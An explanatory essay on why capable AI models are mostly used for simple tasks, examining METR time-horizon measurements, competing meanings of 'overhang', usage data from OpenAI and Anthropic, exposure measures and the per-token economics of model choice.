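# Why powerful AI systems are mostly used for simple tasks, and what the gap means for economics and safety

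## What does it mean to use an AI system below its capability?

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. The strongest ones on sale in 2026 can also do long stretches of skilled technical work, but many of the requests they receive are for small tasks, such as shortening an email or tidying a paragraph. Economists, AI companies and AI safety researchers are all interested in the gap between what these systems can do and what people use them for. They often call it "overhang", but they use the word for several different gaps.

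An office manager might paste a twelve-line email into a chat window and ask Claude Opus 4.6, a model the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, for a version half as long. The model does this in a few seconds. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates that the same model succeeds about half the time at programming tasks that take a human expert twelve hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists this figure from METR's data file.

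### One model, two jobs

The office manager and a programmer with a twelve-hour problem can use the same trained model. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until it predicts text well and, in later stages, answers questions and solves problems. The numbers then stay fixed, and the company loads copies of the model onto its servers. Each copy can shorten an email one moment and repair a database the next. The industry calls the most capable general-purpose models at a given date *frontier models*. Models lose that label quickly as newer ones are released, as Opus 4.6 already has.

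Models process text in *tokens*, units that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 150-word email is roughly 200 tokens. A company that wants a model inside its own software uses an *API* (application programming interface). Its program sends text to the provider's servers and receives text back, and the company pays by the token.

The email takes only one such exchange. Programming requires additional software, because a model on its own can only produce text. This software, called a *harness* or scaffold, turns some of that text into actions. The model writes a command, such as one to run a program's tests, and the harness executes it and adds the result to the text the model works from. If the result includes an error message, the model can use it to write the next command, and this loop can repeat hundreds of times. An *agent* is a model in a harness that takes many steps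 towards a goal with little human direction. Anthropic sells a harness for programming called Claude Code, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells one called Codex.

### Why the ceiling is not a fixed number

The *capability ceiling* of a system is the best performance it reaches with good instructions, tools, time and computing effort. METR's twelve hours can't be read as a ceiling in the way that a car's top speed can, because of how METR arrives at the number.

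METR tests AI agents on over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks, it pays skilled people to do the work and records how long their successful attempts take. It runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% *time horizon* is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

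The length of task Opus 4.6 can complete falls from about twelve hours to about 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. The twelve-hour estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The 70-minute figure matters more to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, and that person may need an even higher success rate, since 80% means one failure in five.

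The harness also matters. Before the scored runs, METR tries each model on a small practice set, picks a harness that suits it and fixes spurious failures. Afterwards, its staff check whether the model had enough tokens to finish. People disagree about how much all this helps. In the discussion under *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, an essay about hidden abilities in existing models, one participant cites Claude Opus 4's scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The model scored 67% with little more than a command line, compared with 74% for the better result. The participant argued that this shows harnesses matter less than people suppose, which may be true on that test.

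Effort is another setting. Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which also uses tokens. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without these steps ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) and puts its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks differ from METR's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an office that runs Astra without these steps is using it well below its capability.

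Estimates of a model's capability also depend on the choice of test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new estimates for the same models after METR enlarged its task set and changed the software that runs it. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

It is also unclear how well tidy tests describe real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Inside OpenAI, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A model from eight months earlier completed about the same share of twelve-hour tasks on METR's tests. OpenAI's rate also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that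 serves finished models to users. The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

A measured capability ceiling can therefore be too low, because someone may later build a better harness. It can also be too high for work that is very different from the test. The measurement applies only to a particular model, harness, level of effort and kind of task.

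### Three gaps and four cases

People who call AI underused may mean any of three things. The first is *overprovision*, which is using a stronger model than the task needs. The second is the *adoption gap*, the difference between the work AI could do and the work people give it. The third is that a model may have abilities nobody has yet brought out with the right instructions, tools, training or amount of computation. Researchers call trying to bring out these abilities *elicitation*.

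Four cases show how these differ.

| Case | Overprovision? | Adoption gap? | Ability not yet elicited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A top model summarises an email | Yes, if a cheaper model would do as well | No | No |
| A small model summarises the same email | No | No | No |
| A firm has an AI licence, but its bookkeeper reconciles the accounts by hand | No, since no model is running | Yes, if AI can do the job to the firm's standard | No |
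| A model fails a test until somebody gives it better tools | No | No | Yes, until the tools arrive |

The conditions in the table need some care, because how capable a model must be to summarize an email depends on the email, and nobody can be sure of that before reading it. Zvi's *AI #189* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, at $0.10 and $0.50 (by the usual convention, per million input and output tokens). A model like this will probably be good enough for an email about a delivery date, but it may not be if the sixth paragraph contains a veiled threat to sue.

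Reconciling accounts means matching each line of a bank statement to an entry in the firm's books and investigating the lines that don't match. It is hard to say whether AI can do this, because the upper limit of its capability is hard to establish. If an agent gets most lines right but the bookkeeper must still check every one, the firm loses very little by not using it. Having a licence shows only that the firm doesn't lack access. There is some evidence of firms that have access but leave capabilities unused. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that among paying users of ChatGPT Enterprise who were active in a given month, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning. Some of them may have had nothing to analyse.

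The fourth case is hard to recognise until the better tools exist. In Anthropic's Project Vend experiment, an agent ran a small shop and made many mistakes. Anthropic thought many of them very likely came from a lack of careful prompts and easier business tools. One commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* quoted this explanation with approval, while another replied that models may just be worse at this sort of work than at coding. Both explanations fit the mistakes, at least until someone repeats the experiment with better tools. It is also a borderline case when a model succeeds because of further training, since one can say either that the training drew out an existing ability or that it added a new one.

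The essay also argues that much of what a model can do goes undiscovered because companies rush to the next model before they have studied the current one. One of its critics guesses that the undiscovered part has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to draw out most of the capabilities that are easy to reach. The critic's guess seems more convincing for coding, where developers have put in enormous effort, than for running a shop.

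Suppose the firm with the bookkeeper moves its email summaries from the top model to the small one. This removes the overprovision but leaves the adoption gap unchanged, because the bookkeeper is still matching lines by hand. Handing the accounts to the top model instead would narrow the adoption gap, though it might create some new overprovision. If a software company releases a harness that makes agents dependable at bookkeeping for the first time, it elicits an ability and so widens the adoption gap at every firm that continues to do the work by hand.

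This makes raw usage statistics hard to interpret. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to frontier models per active business user grew 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while requests of all kinds grew 1.4-fold. Businesses may have been giving the models harder work, or they may have been sending the same work to more capable models. OpenAI found that departments where a new model had improved more on tests resembling real work tended to shift more of their requests to frontier models, which suggests the work was getting harder. But the correlation across 19 departments was only 0.34.

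### Why idle capability need not be waste

A personal computer used for letters could also run a payroll or simulate airflow over a wing, and it sits idle most of the time. Few owners feel cheated, because manufacturers make so many general-purpose computers that one fit only for letters would hardly cost less, and the owner can also use the computer for accounts when needed. It is wasteful when the owner pays extra for power that brings no benefit, or misses a benefit that would have been worth the effort.

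The comparison fits a flat monthly subscription fairly well. It fits the API less well, because providers usually charge more per token for a stronger model and every request adds to the bill, though one email adds very little. As for the adoption gap, a bookkeeper who would need as long to check an agent's work as to do the job loses nothing by doing it without the agent.

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) makes the same comparison but draws a different lesson. It treats the arrival of computers as proof that people who throw themselves into a new technology reach a new level of productivity. Both lessons can be true, for different owners. The comparison fails completely for abilities that nobody has elicited, because a computer comes with a specification, while no one has a complete list of what a frontier model can do. Some of the unlisted abilities might be dangerous.

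### How "overhang" changed its meaning

The word "overhang" entered discussions of AI as a term for a possible nasty surprise. In AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, it means that when somebody first writes the software for powerful AI, the world already has enough computers to run many such systems at once. The first system would then very probably be followed by many others almost immediately. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and one commenter on *Taboo compute overhang* recalls that the context was how abruptly advanced AI would take off. This version of the term refers to idle chips and does not involve users.

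*Taboo compute overhang* criticizes researchers for using the term, and the related term "compute overhang", in several senses. The post proposes a standard meaning, that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, but prefers that people define the term each time or stop using it.

Others applied the word "overhang" to models instead of chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in March 2023 that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang", because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew at the time of release how far its abilities extended. He concluded that nobody knew the full range of possible misuse either (quoted in Willison, 2023). Clark used the term for abilities not yet elicited, and he still meant it as a warning.

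By the end of 2025, people who sell AI models were using the word "overhang" too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote of a "model overhang", which Storyboard18's *Satya Nadella flags model overhang risk in 2026* (2025) summarised as capabilities advancing faster than their real-world impact. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* reported that people might tap the unused capability through new prompting techniques, further training or better choices of what to use a model for. This account does not separate elicitation from adoption. The Decoder also reported that Nadella expected developers to move from single models to systems that combine several models and agents with memory and tools, so his remedy included harnesses too.

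OpenAI took up the theme within weeks and defined the gap in more than one way. On 18 January 2026 it described the capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the *value* that people, businesses and countries get from them at scale. Its report three days later described the gap as between "what AI tools can do and how typical users are using them". *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), an announcement OpenAI published the same day as the report, described it as between those who take advantage of the tools and everyone else. A country could close this last gap and still have large gaps of the first two kinds if even its heaviest users used the tools far below their capability.

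OpenAI's claim also has a commercial side. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* noted that OpenAI was reportedly considering plans at up to $20,000 a month and would need much better agents to justify such prices. The claim can still be true, but OpenAI's way of measuring it has limits. OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the ones a model uses for intermediate steps, among subscribers to the same paid plan. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median subscriber. This compares heavy users with ordinary ones, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that it does not accurately measure the true ceiling of the tools. The measure relies on harder questions typically needing more reasoning, which is fair on average. But token use also rises when someone turns up the effort on easy questions, so a subscriber who sets the model to reason at length about every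 short email appears in these figures to be closing the overhang.

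## How far does everyday use fall short of what systems can do?

Measuring the gap directly requires knowing both how much of a piece of work an AI system could do to an acceptable standard and how much of it people hand over. AI companies' records of customer requests provide evidence only about the second. The companies have published a good deal of data from these records, along with some surveys, but these publications can lead to very different estimates of the gap.

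### What people ask ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, uses a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model labeled one message from each conversation by topic, so no researcher read anyone's chats.

Nearly 80% of use fell under three topics. "Practical guidance" covers tutoring, how-to advice and help with ideas. "Seeking information" is close to a web search. In the paper's example, a runner seeks information by asking for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times and seeks guidance by asking for a training plan suited to her fitness. "Writing" includes drafting, but about two thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user supplied. Only 4.2% of messages concerned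 computer programming, the kind of work METR's tests rely on most.

The sample leaves out business, enterprise and education accounts, so it misses many of the people most likely to give ChatGPT long pieces of work. It also leaves out minors, people who weren't logged in and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Because each conversation contributes one message, a sixty-message project counts about as much as a single question about a recipe.

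OpenAI publishes newer figures in a series called Signals, which applies the same labelling instructions to a million consumer messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examines the files for the October 2026 edition, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) covers the same release.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
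|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related messages, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

People appear to have been giving ChatGPT less technical work as the models have become better at it, but this may be because programmers have moved to products that the series leaves out. It excludes Codex and enterprise accounts, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says that it probably underrepresents business and technical use for this reason. Anthropic (2026) saw such a move with its model, Claude. The March edition of its Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude, describes coding as migrating from the chat website to more automated workflows.

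The share of messages that are about work can also fall while their number rises. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that work messages fell from 47% to 27% of consumer messages between June 2024 and June 2025. The number of work messages more than tripled over the same year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but their share fell because other messages grew even faster.

Small changes in these series are unreliable. The 2025 paper put seeking information at 24% of use in mid-2025, while Signals put it at 18.3% for June 2025 using the same labelling instructions. Search Engine Journal notes that OpenAI hasn't explained the difference. Some of it may arise because the two sources sample conversations differently. A topic's measured share can therefore differ by almost six points even when people's use hasn't changed.

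### Work messages

In *Work at the Frontier*, published in July 2026, OpenAI's researchers randomly sampled more than 800,000 work messages from US users and matched each one to an activity in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks. Exame's *ChatGPT apaga fronteiras entre empregos em 43,5% das tarefas* (2026) reports that 61.5% of the messages were for generic work such as writing emails, summarising texts and arranging meetings.

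The remaining 38.5% involved tasks specific to an occupation, and in 43.5% of these the occupation wasn't the user's own. The Decoder's *OpenAI says more workers are using ChatGPT to do other people's jobs* mentions contract reviews, data analysis and fixing websites. Reviewing a lease for a shop owner is harder than writing an email, and without ChatGPT the review might not have been done at all. The study counts messages but doesn't track hours, whether anyone used the answers, or whether a specialist checked them.

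The mix of tasks looks similar outside the United States, and use is slowly spreading to less common ones. Correcting and revising documents made up 17.1% of classified work messages in France in the third quarter of 2026, down from 24.4% in early 2025, according to Clubic's *Ce que les Français demandent vraiment à ChatGPT au travail* (2026). Legal and regulatory advice came fourth at 4.2%, ahead of programming at 2.8%. Across 74 countries, the ten most common work activities fell from an average of 56% of messages to 51.1% over the same period.

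Claude's users look quite different from ChatGPT's. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Among work conversations in the chat window and in Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks, 20% produced documents or reports, 7% email drafts and 6% analyses or summaries. These categories don't match OpenAI's, so the shares can't be compared directly with its 61.5%. But Chatterji and colleagues had already found a similar contrast in programming, which made up about a third of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier study. They attributed it partly to the two companies' different kinds of customers. Estimates of everyday use therefore depend on which company's customers they cover.

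### A topic is not a level of difficulty

The topic figures don't measure how difficult tasks are, though people often cite them as if editing were easy and programming hard. Fixing the commas in a party invitation and finding two contradictory clauses in a sixty-page loan agreement can both be correctly labeled as critiquing text the user supplied. A small model could fix the invitation, while a large one might miss the contradiction in the loan agreement.

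Computing effort is a somewhat better guide. Anthropic's June edition compares how many tokens different kinds of work conversations use, including Claude's internal reasoning. Conversations that build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. Tasks from better-paid occupations also tend to use more, but there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. A question about whether two drugs are safe together can be short and have a short answer, but answering it correctly may take a lot of knowledge.

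Counting messages also distorts the picture, because people send fewer of them when they delegate more of the work. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that does so contains a single human prompt. As people shift towards delegation, any message count that includes both products would therefore make delegated work look rarer than it is.

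OpenAI's own publications also differ on whether asking questions is a lesser use. Chatterji and colleagues classified about 49% of messages as asking (seeking information or advice), 40% as doing (having ChatGPT produce something) and 11% as expressing (neither). Asking messages were growing faster than doing messages and got better ratings from users. They argue that much of ChatGPT's economic value comes from helping people make decisions, especially in jobs where a good decision is worth a lot. Four months later, OpenAI's overhang report described the move "from asking questions to delegating tasks" as the way for countries to catch up.

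The economists have the stronger argument, at least for work where the hard part is making a decision. A doctor who asks AI one good question about a puzzling test result may gain more than a colleague who has it write a week's worth of newsletters. Delegation matters more for work that is mostly producing things, such as software or routine reports. The topic figures don't measure how much of each kind of work there is.

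### Heavy users as a yardstick

OpenAI's overhang report measures computing effort rather than topics. It finds that heavy subscribers use seven times as much as median subscribers. Heavy users use almost three times as much reasoning per message, so they must also send over twice as many messages. This estimate is rough, because the heaviest users per message may not be the heaviest users overall. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as much as the median subscriber, which OpenAI presents as a sign that the sevenfold gap understates the overhang. But an average is usually well above a median when a few people use a great deal, and the employees of an AI company have unusual jobs.

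A more basic problem is that the ratio between heavy and median users measures inequality of use. It would measure distance from the limit of what the systems can do only if heavy users had already reached that limit. Suppose the median subscriber uses 1,000 reasoning tokens a day and the heavy user 7,000. If everyone doubles their use next year, everyone moves closer to the limit, but the ratio is still seven. If instead the heavy users halve their use and the median stays the same, the ratio falls to 3.5 and the overhang appears to have shrunk by half.

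OpenAI restricts the comparison to Plus subscribers so that everyone in it has the same tools. This is sensible, but it makes differences between countries harder to interpret. Subscribers in leading countries use three times as much reasoning as those in lagging ones, and the highest averages are in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam. A likely explanation, given in OpenAI's methodology note, is that a $20 monthly subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay for it there may be unusually keen. If so, the ranking depends more on who subscribes than on how well a country uses AI.

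heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* makes several further objections. OpenAI can't see what people in a country do with other companies' models. Heavier use of reasoning in ChatGPT doesn't show that a company or a country has become more productive, let alone that the reasoning caused it. It also doubts that Enterprise users who never touch data analysis all have data to analyse. That excuse works less well for the 12% who had never used search, since there can't be many office jobs in which nobody looks anything up. So the figure for search is smaller but probably better evidence of neglected features.

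Discussing OpenAI's commercial interest, heise online adds that subscriptions don't cover the company's costs and that governments that come to rely on its services would find it slow and costly to leave. The report doesn't discuss any of this. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the word "overhang", which presents differences between customers as a shortfall that customers should fix by buying more.

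Evidence that deeper use brings more benefit is limited. The overhang report cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 enterprises, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. These savings are self-reported, and people whose work suits the advanced features would both use them more and save more time. The survey comes from OpenAI's first report on enterprise AI, which also drew on usage data from a million business customers. LeadDev's *OpenAI report* (2025) summarises it as finding large firms still in the "early innings".

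OpenAI has since applied the same method to whole firms. *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* compares firms at the 95th percentile of usage with typical ones and finds that they use 3.5 times as much "intelligence" per worker, up from twice as much a year earlier. The number of messages explains only 36% of the difference. The largest difference was in Codex, where the leading firms sent 16 times as many messages per worker. This suggests that firms differ mostly in the kind of work they hand over, and much less in how often their staff use chat.

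In a later edition, OpenAI reports a gap of 8.3 times. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 3.5, because both the groups and the unit have changed. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* defines the leading firms as the top 10% by usage and the typical ones as the middle 10%, and the new ratio counts output tokens per active user. OpenAI says the gap is widening, and it may well be. But firms enter the top group by using a lot, so their count is almost bound to be high. Output tokens also don't measure how much gets done, since an agent that rewrites a program three times before the tests pass produces more of them than one that gets it right the first time.

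### Tasks AI could do and tasks it is seen doing

A better design would start from a list of the work people do and identify which parts AI could help with and which it does. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) attempt this in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a paper Anthropic published in March. Their measure, *observed exposure*, takes five steps to calculate.

1. They take the tasks that O*NET lists for around 800 occupations in the United States.
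2. They attach to each task a feasibility score from an earlier paper by Eloundou and colleagues (2023). The score is 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the task, 0.5 if it would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.
3. They count a feasible task as covered if it turns up often enough in work-related use of Claude.
4. They weight each covered task by how people do it. Fully automated use counts in full, and use in which a person works alongside Claude counts for half.
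5. They average the tasks of each occupation, weighted by the time each task takes, and then average occupations into broad groups, weighted by employment.

Suppose a bookkeeper spends half her time entering invoices, 30% writing to suppliers and 20% reconciling accounts, and a language model alone could double the speed of all three. Her job's feasibility score is then 100%. Suppose also that Claude's traffic contains many invoices that firms process automatically, many supplier letters that people write with Claude, and hardly any reconciliation. The invoices contribute 50 points, the letters 15 (half of their 30), and reconciliation nothing, so her observed exposure is 65%.

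In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of the work is feasible for AI and 33% is covered. In office and administrative occupations, 90% is feasible. Coverage varies widely between individual occupations. It is 75% for computer programmers and 67% for data entry keyers, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have jobs with no coverage.

The 61-point difference between 94% and 33% comes closer to measuring the adoption gap than anything in the ChatGPT data, but several features of the method push the figure up or down.

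Counting work done with Claude's help at half weight inflates the gap. In the bookkeeper's case, 15 of the missing 35 points come from letters she already writes with Claude's help. If programmers used Claude's help on every task but never let it work alone, their coverage could not rise above 50%. The weighting makes sense for the paper's aim of predicting effects on employment, where automation probably matters more, but less sense for measuring unused capability, since some tasks go best when a person stays involved.

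The threshold in step 3 has the opposite effect. Once a task turns up often enough, it counts as covered for the whole occupation, including everyone who still does it without AI. So even with 33% coverage, computing staff could be using AI in much less than 33% of their working hours.

The usage data come from one company, so they leave out the many people who do these tasks with ChatGPT or another model. They also don't record who is asking. The method assigns each task in Claude's traffic to the occupations that usually perform it, so when a shop owner has her lease reviewed, that adds to the coverage of lawyers' tasks. In Anthropic's June edition, managers make up 23% of the people who answered its survey, but management tasks make up only 4% of sessions.

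The feasibility scores are the weakest part. They reflect language models as of early 2023, about three years before a model could complete half of METR's twelve-hour programming tasks. Tasks rated infeasible then may be feasible now, so the 94% may be too low, and the scores for less technical jobs even more so. A small sign of this is that 3% of Claude use is for tasks with a score of 0.

A task counts as "feasible" if a model could help a person do it in half the time. The person might still have to do half the work, so the 94% doesn't measure how much of the job AI could take over. The figure reflects people's judgement of whether a model would help substantially, not the limit of what AI can do. The paper's chart therefore doesn't show that AI could do 94% of computing work, or that it does 33%.

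The paper's best example of the gap is authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies. A language model could in theory speed up this task, which Eloundou and colleagues gave the full score, but Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. The obstacle may be law, software or the need for a person to verify the result. The measure doesn't show which it is, or whether the pharmacy would gain anything from using a language model.

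PPC Land's summary of the March 2026 Economic Index reports that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs, barely a larger share than in the previous edition. This is a cruder measure of coverage, without the half weights, but it suggests that people had by then tried Claude on most of the kinds of work they were readily inclined to use it for.

### What users think AI could do

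In April 2026 Anthropic began asking Claude's users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. They chose from five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all". The analysis in the June edition covers about 9,700 people whose answers Anthropic could link to a sample of their sessions.

On average, respondents' answers were higher than observed exposure and lower than the feasibility scores, and people in jobs that scored higher on either measure also gave higher answers. The survey asked what AI *could* do, so Anthropic's conclusion that respondents use AI for more than the index records doesn't quite follow. The difference between the answers and observed exposure may include work that people believe AI could do but still do themselves, which would be the adoption gap as users see it. Anthropic's other explanations, that the survey reached unusually active users and that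 nobody performs every task on an occupation's list, could also explain part of the difference.

The sample differs greatly from the general workforce. About 30% of respondents worked in computing occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the few weeks it examined, so the sample is mostly missing people who had given up on Claude because it didn't help them.

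Answers also varied with experience. People with at least 15 years of work experience estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their work than people in their first year did, by about 10 percentage points. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the experienced workers mentioned judgement, knowledge of context and managing people more than others did. They may know better what their job involves, or junior staff may have more tasks that AI can do, in which case both groups are right about their own work.

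People who hand whole tasks to Claude more often also gave higher answers. Anthropic suggests that they may have learned what Claude can do by delegating, or may have delegated because they already believed in it. If people learn by delegating, many light users underestimate the tools, and a few supervised attempts might narrow the gap by changing their minds. If belief comes first, light users may be right about what the tools can do for their own work.

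### Why one percentage can't state the gap

These measurements agree that short, general tasks make up much of what people send to chatbots, that a minority of people and firms use the same tools far more intensively, and that many job tasks a language model could speed up hardly appear in Claude's traffic. AI companies supplied nearly all of the data, but the pattern doesn't depend on any one method. The choice of what to count can change whether the gap looks large or small.

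An office might have four bookkeepers like the one above. All four use Claude to write supplier letters, and each sends it 20 messages a day for this. One also uses an agent to enter her invoices, which takes a single instruction each morning. The other three type invoices in by hand, and nobody uses AI to reconcile accounts.

Of the office's 81 daily messages, 80 concern writing, so a topic count would suggest that AI does almost nothing there except letters. Observed exposure for this office alone would be 65%, because invoices appear in the records as an automated task and count in full. AI has a part in 42.5% of the office's work, measured by the time the work takes by hand. Letters account for 30% and a quarter of the invoices for the other 12.5%. The bookkeeper with the agent probably uses many times the tokens of her colleagues, so OpenAI's method would show a large overhang.

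When a second bookkeeper hands over her invoices to AI, the share of work in which AI takes part rises to 55%. Observed exposure stays at 65%, and writing still accounts for 80 of 82 messages.

Even the 55% figure doesn't show whether office use falls short of what the best model can do or of what the model in use can do. In Anthropic's June data, Opus, its most capable line of models at the time, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Most people who write letters with Claude are therefore using a smaller model, and they may be quite close to the limit of what that model can do. Bookkeepers who still type in invoices may fall far short of what any model can do.

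## Why do simple tasks go to powerful models?

Someone who uses the strongest model for a short letter usually has little reason to switch. A weaker model would cost less, but the saving on a single request isn't worth the time it takes to choose one. The savings add up only for whoever pays for millions of requests, and that is often not the person using the model.

### What one email costs

Suppose an office worker wants a summary of a long email. The email and her instructions come to about 1,000 tokens (750 words), and the summary to 100 tokens (75 words). GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's developer reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The job therefore costs 1.5 cents, one cent for the input and half a cent for the output. A model priced at $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens does the same job for 0.015 cents, a hundredth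 of the price.

The small model saves just under 1.5 cents. A worker who costs her employer $60 an hour costs 1.67 cents a second, so the saving is worth less than a second of her time. If she spends two seconds choosing a model, her time costs the firm more than the small model saves.

A company that summarises ten million such emails a day, perhaps as a feature of its mail software, would pay $150,000 a day at the higher price and $1,500 at the lower one. The difference is about $54 million a year.

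| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One email | Ten million emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | 1.5 cents | $150,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 0.6 cents | $60,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 0.3 cents | $30,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | 0.15 cents | $15,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | 0.032 cents | $3,200 |
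| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.015 cents | $1,500 |

The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, and the price of GPT-6 Sol, a tier below Astra, comes from OpenAI's help pages. The lowest price, for GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released on 22 September, is less certain because it comes from a vendor's blog (Yotta Labs, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes the previous version as suited to cost-sensitive, high-volume work, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports its prices as the $0.20 and $1.20 in the table. The mail company would notice the price difference between the two versions, but the office worker wouldn't.

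These sums leave out reasoning. Providers charge for a model's intermediate steps as output, even if the user never sees them. Apidog, a software vendor, says this about Claude Fable 5. Astra has five settings for reasoning effort, from "low" to "max", and OpenAI lists none that turns reasoning off. If Astra writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its 100-token summary, the email costs 6.5 cents, more than four times as much as without reasoning. Using a small model that reasons at the same length would then save an amount of money worth about four seconds of the worker's time.

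Large buyers can also pay less than the list price. Both companies charge half for work that can wait, and Anthropic negotiates discounts for high volumes. The mail company might cut its $150,000 cost to $75,000 if its customers don't mind waiting for their summaries, but the small model's price would halve too.

### One model for every customer

A company pays to train a model once, before customers use it. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that these upfront costs are so large that companies will struggle to break even unless they deploy their systems widely. A $1 billion training bill adds a dollar to each request when spread over a billion requests, but only a tenth of a cent when spread over a trillion. AI companies therefore want the same model to serve programmers with a twelve-hour problem and people who need a birthday invitation, as long as each customer pays more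 than it costs to run the model for them.

Fixed costs explain why the strongest model is available for email, but not why customers choose it, since the same companies also sell small models. Anthropic advises customers to use Haiku for simple tasks and Opus for the most complex reasoning.

Subscriptions also help explain the choice. Someone on a flat monthly plan pays nothing extra for the next request, whichever model handles it, so even a slight advantage is reason enough to pick the strongest. Plans usually limit use, so subscribers who expect to run out of Astra messages will save them for harder questions, while those who never come near the limit may as well use Astra for everything.

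Sometimes a simple task goes to a stronger model because the user's plan doesn't offer a smaller one. When OpenAI cut its prices in July 2026, people on its free and Go plans could use the mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in Codex and ChatGPT Work. Only people on more expensive plans could also choose Luna, the smallest model. A free user with a trivial request therefore got a stronger model than someone on a more expensive plan might have chosen.

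Flat pricing is already ending for some of the strongest models. According to Apidog, from 23 June 2026 subscribers' use of Claude Fable 5 was charged to credits at the full $10 and $50 rates. These subscribers now have some reason to care which model shortens their emails, although the difference in cost is still only a cent or two per email.

### Settings nobody revisits

Many people never choose a model. Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain & Company told the Associated Press that many companies and users default to Opus for everything, "including generating emails" (O'Brien, 2026, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad*). Wang advises large businesses that are examining what they get for their AI spending, so she probably sees more of this than is typical. In Anthropic's June data, Opus handled only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations, which doesn't fit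 her description of users in general.

This explanation may fit company software better. A developer building a new feature will often try the strongest model first, to find out whether the feature works at all. Once it works, the developer moves on, and the model may stay in place for a long time because nobody has the job of reviewing that choice until the bill becomes alarming.

The alternatives to powerful models are getting cheaper. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%. Its input had previously cost the same as Claude Haiku 4.5's, $1 per million tokens (Willison, 2026). GPT-6 Luna arrived in September at a tenth of that. A developer who compared prices in June and decided that switching wasn't worth the trouble may have been right then, but might reach a different conclusion at the new prices.

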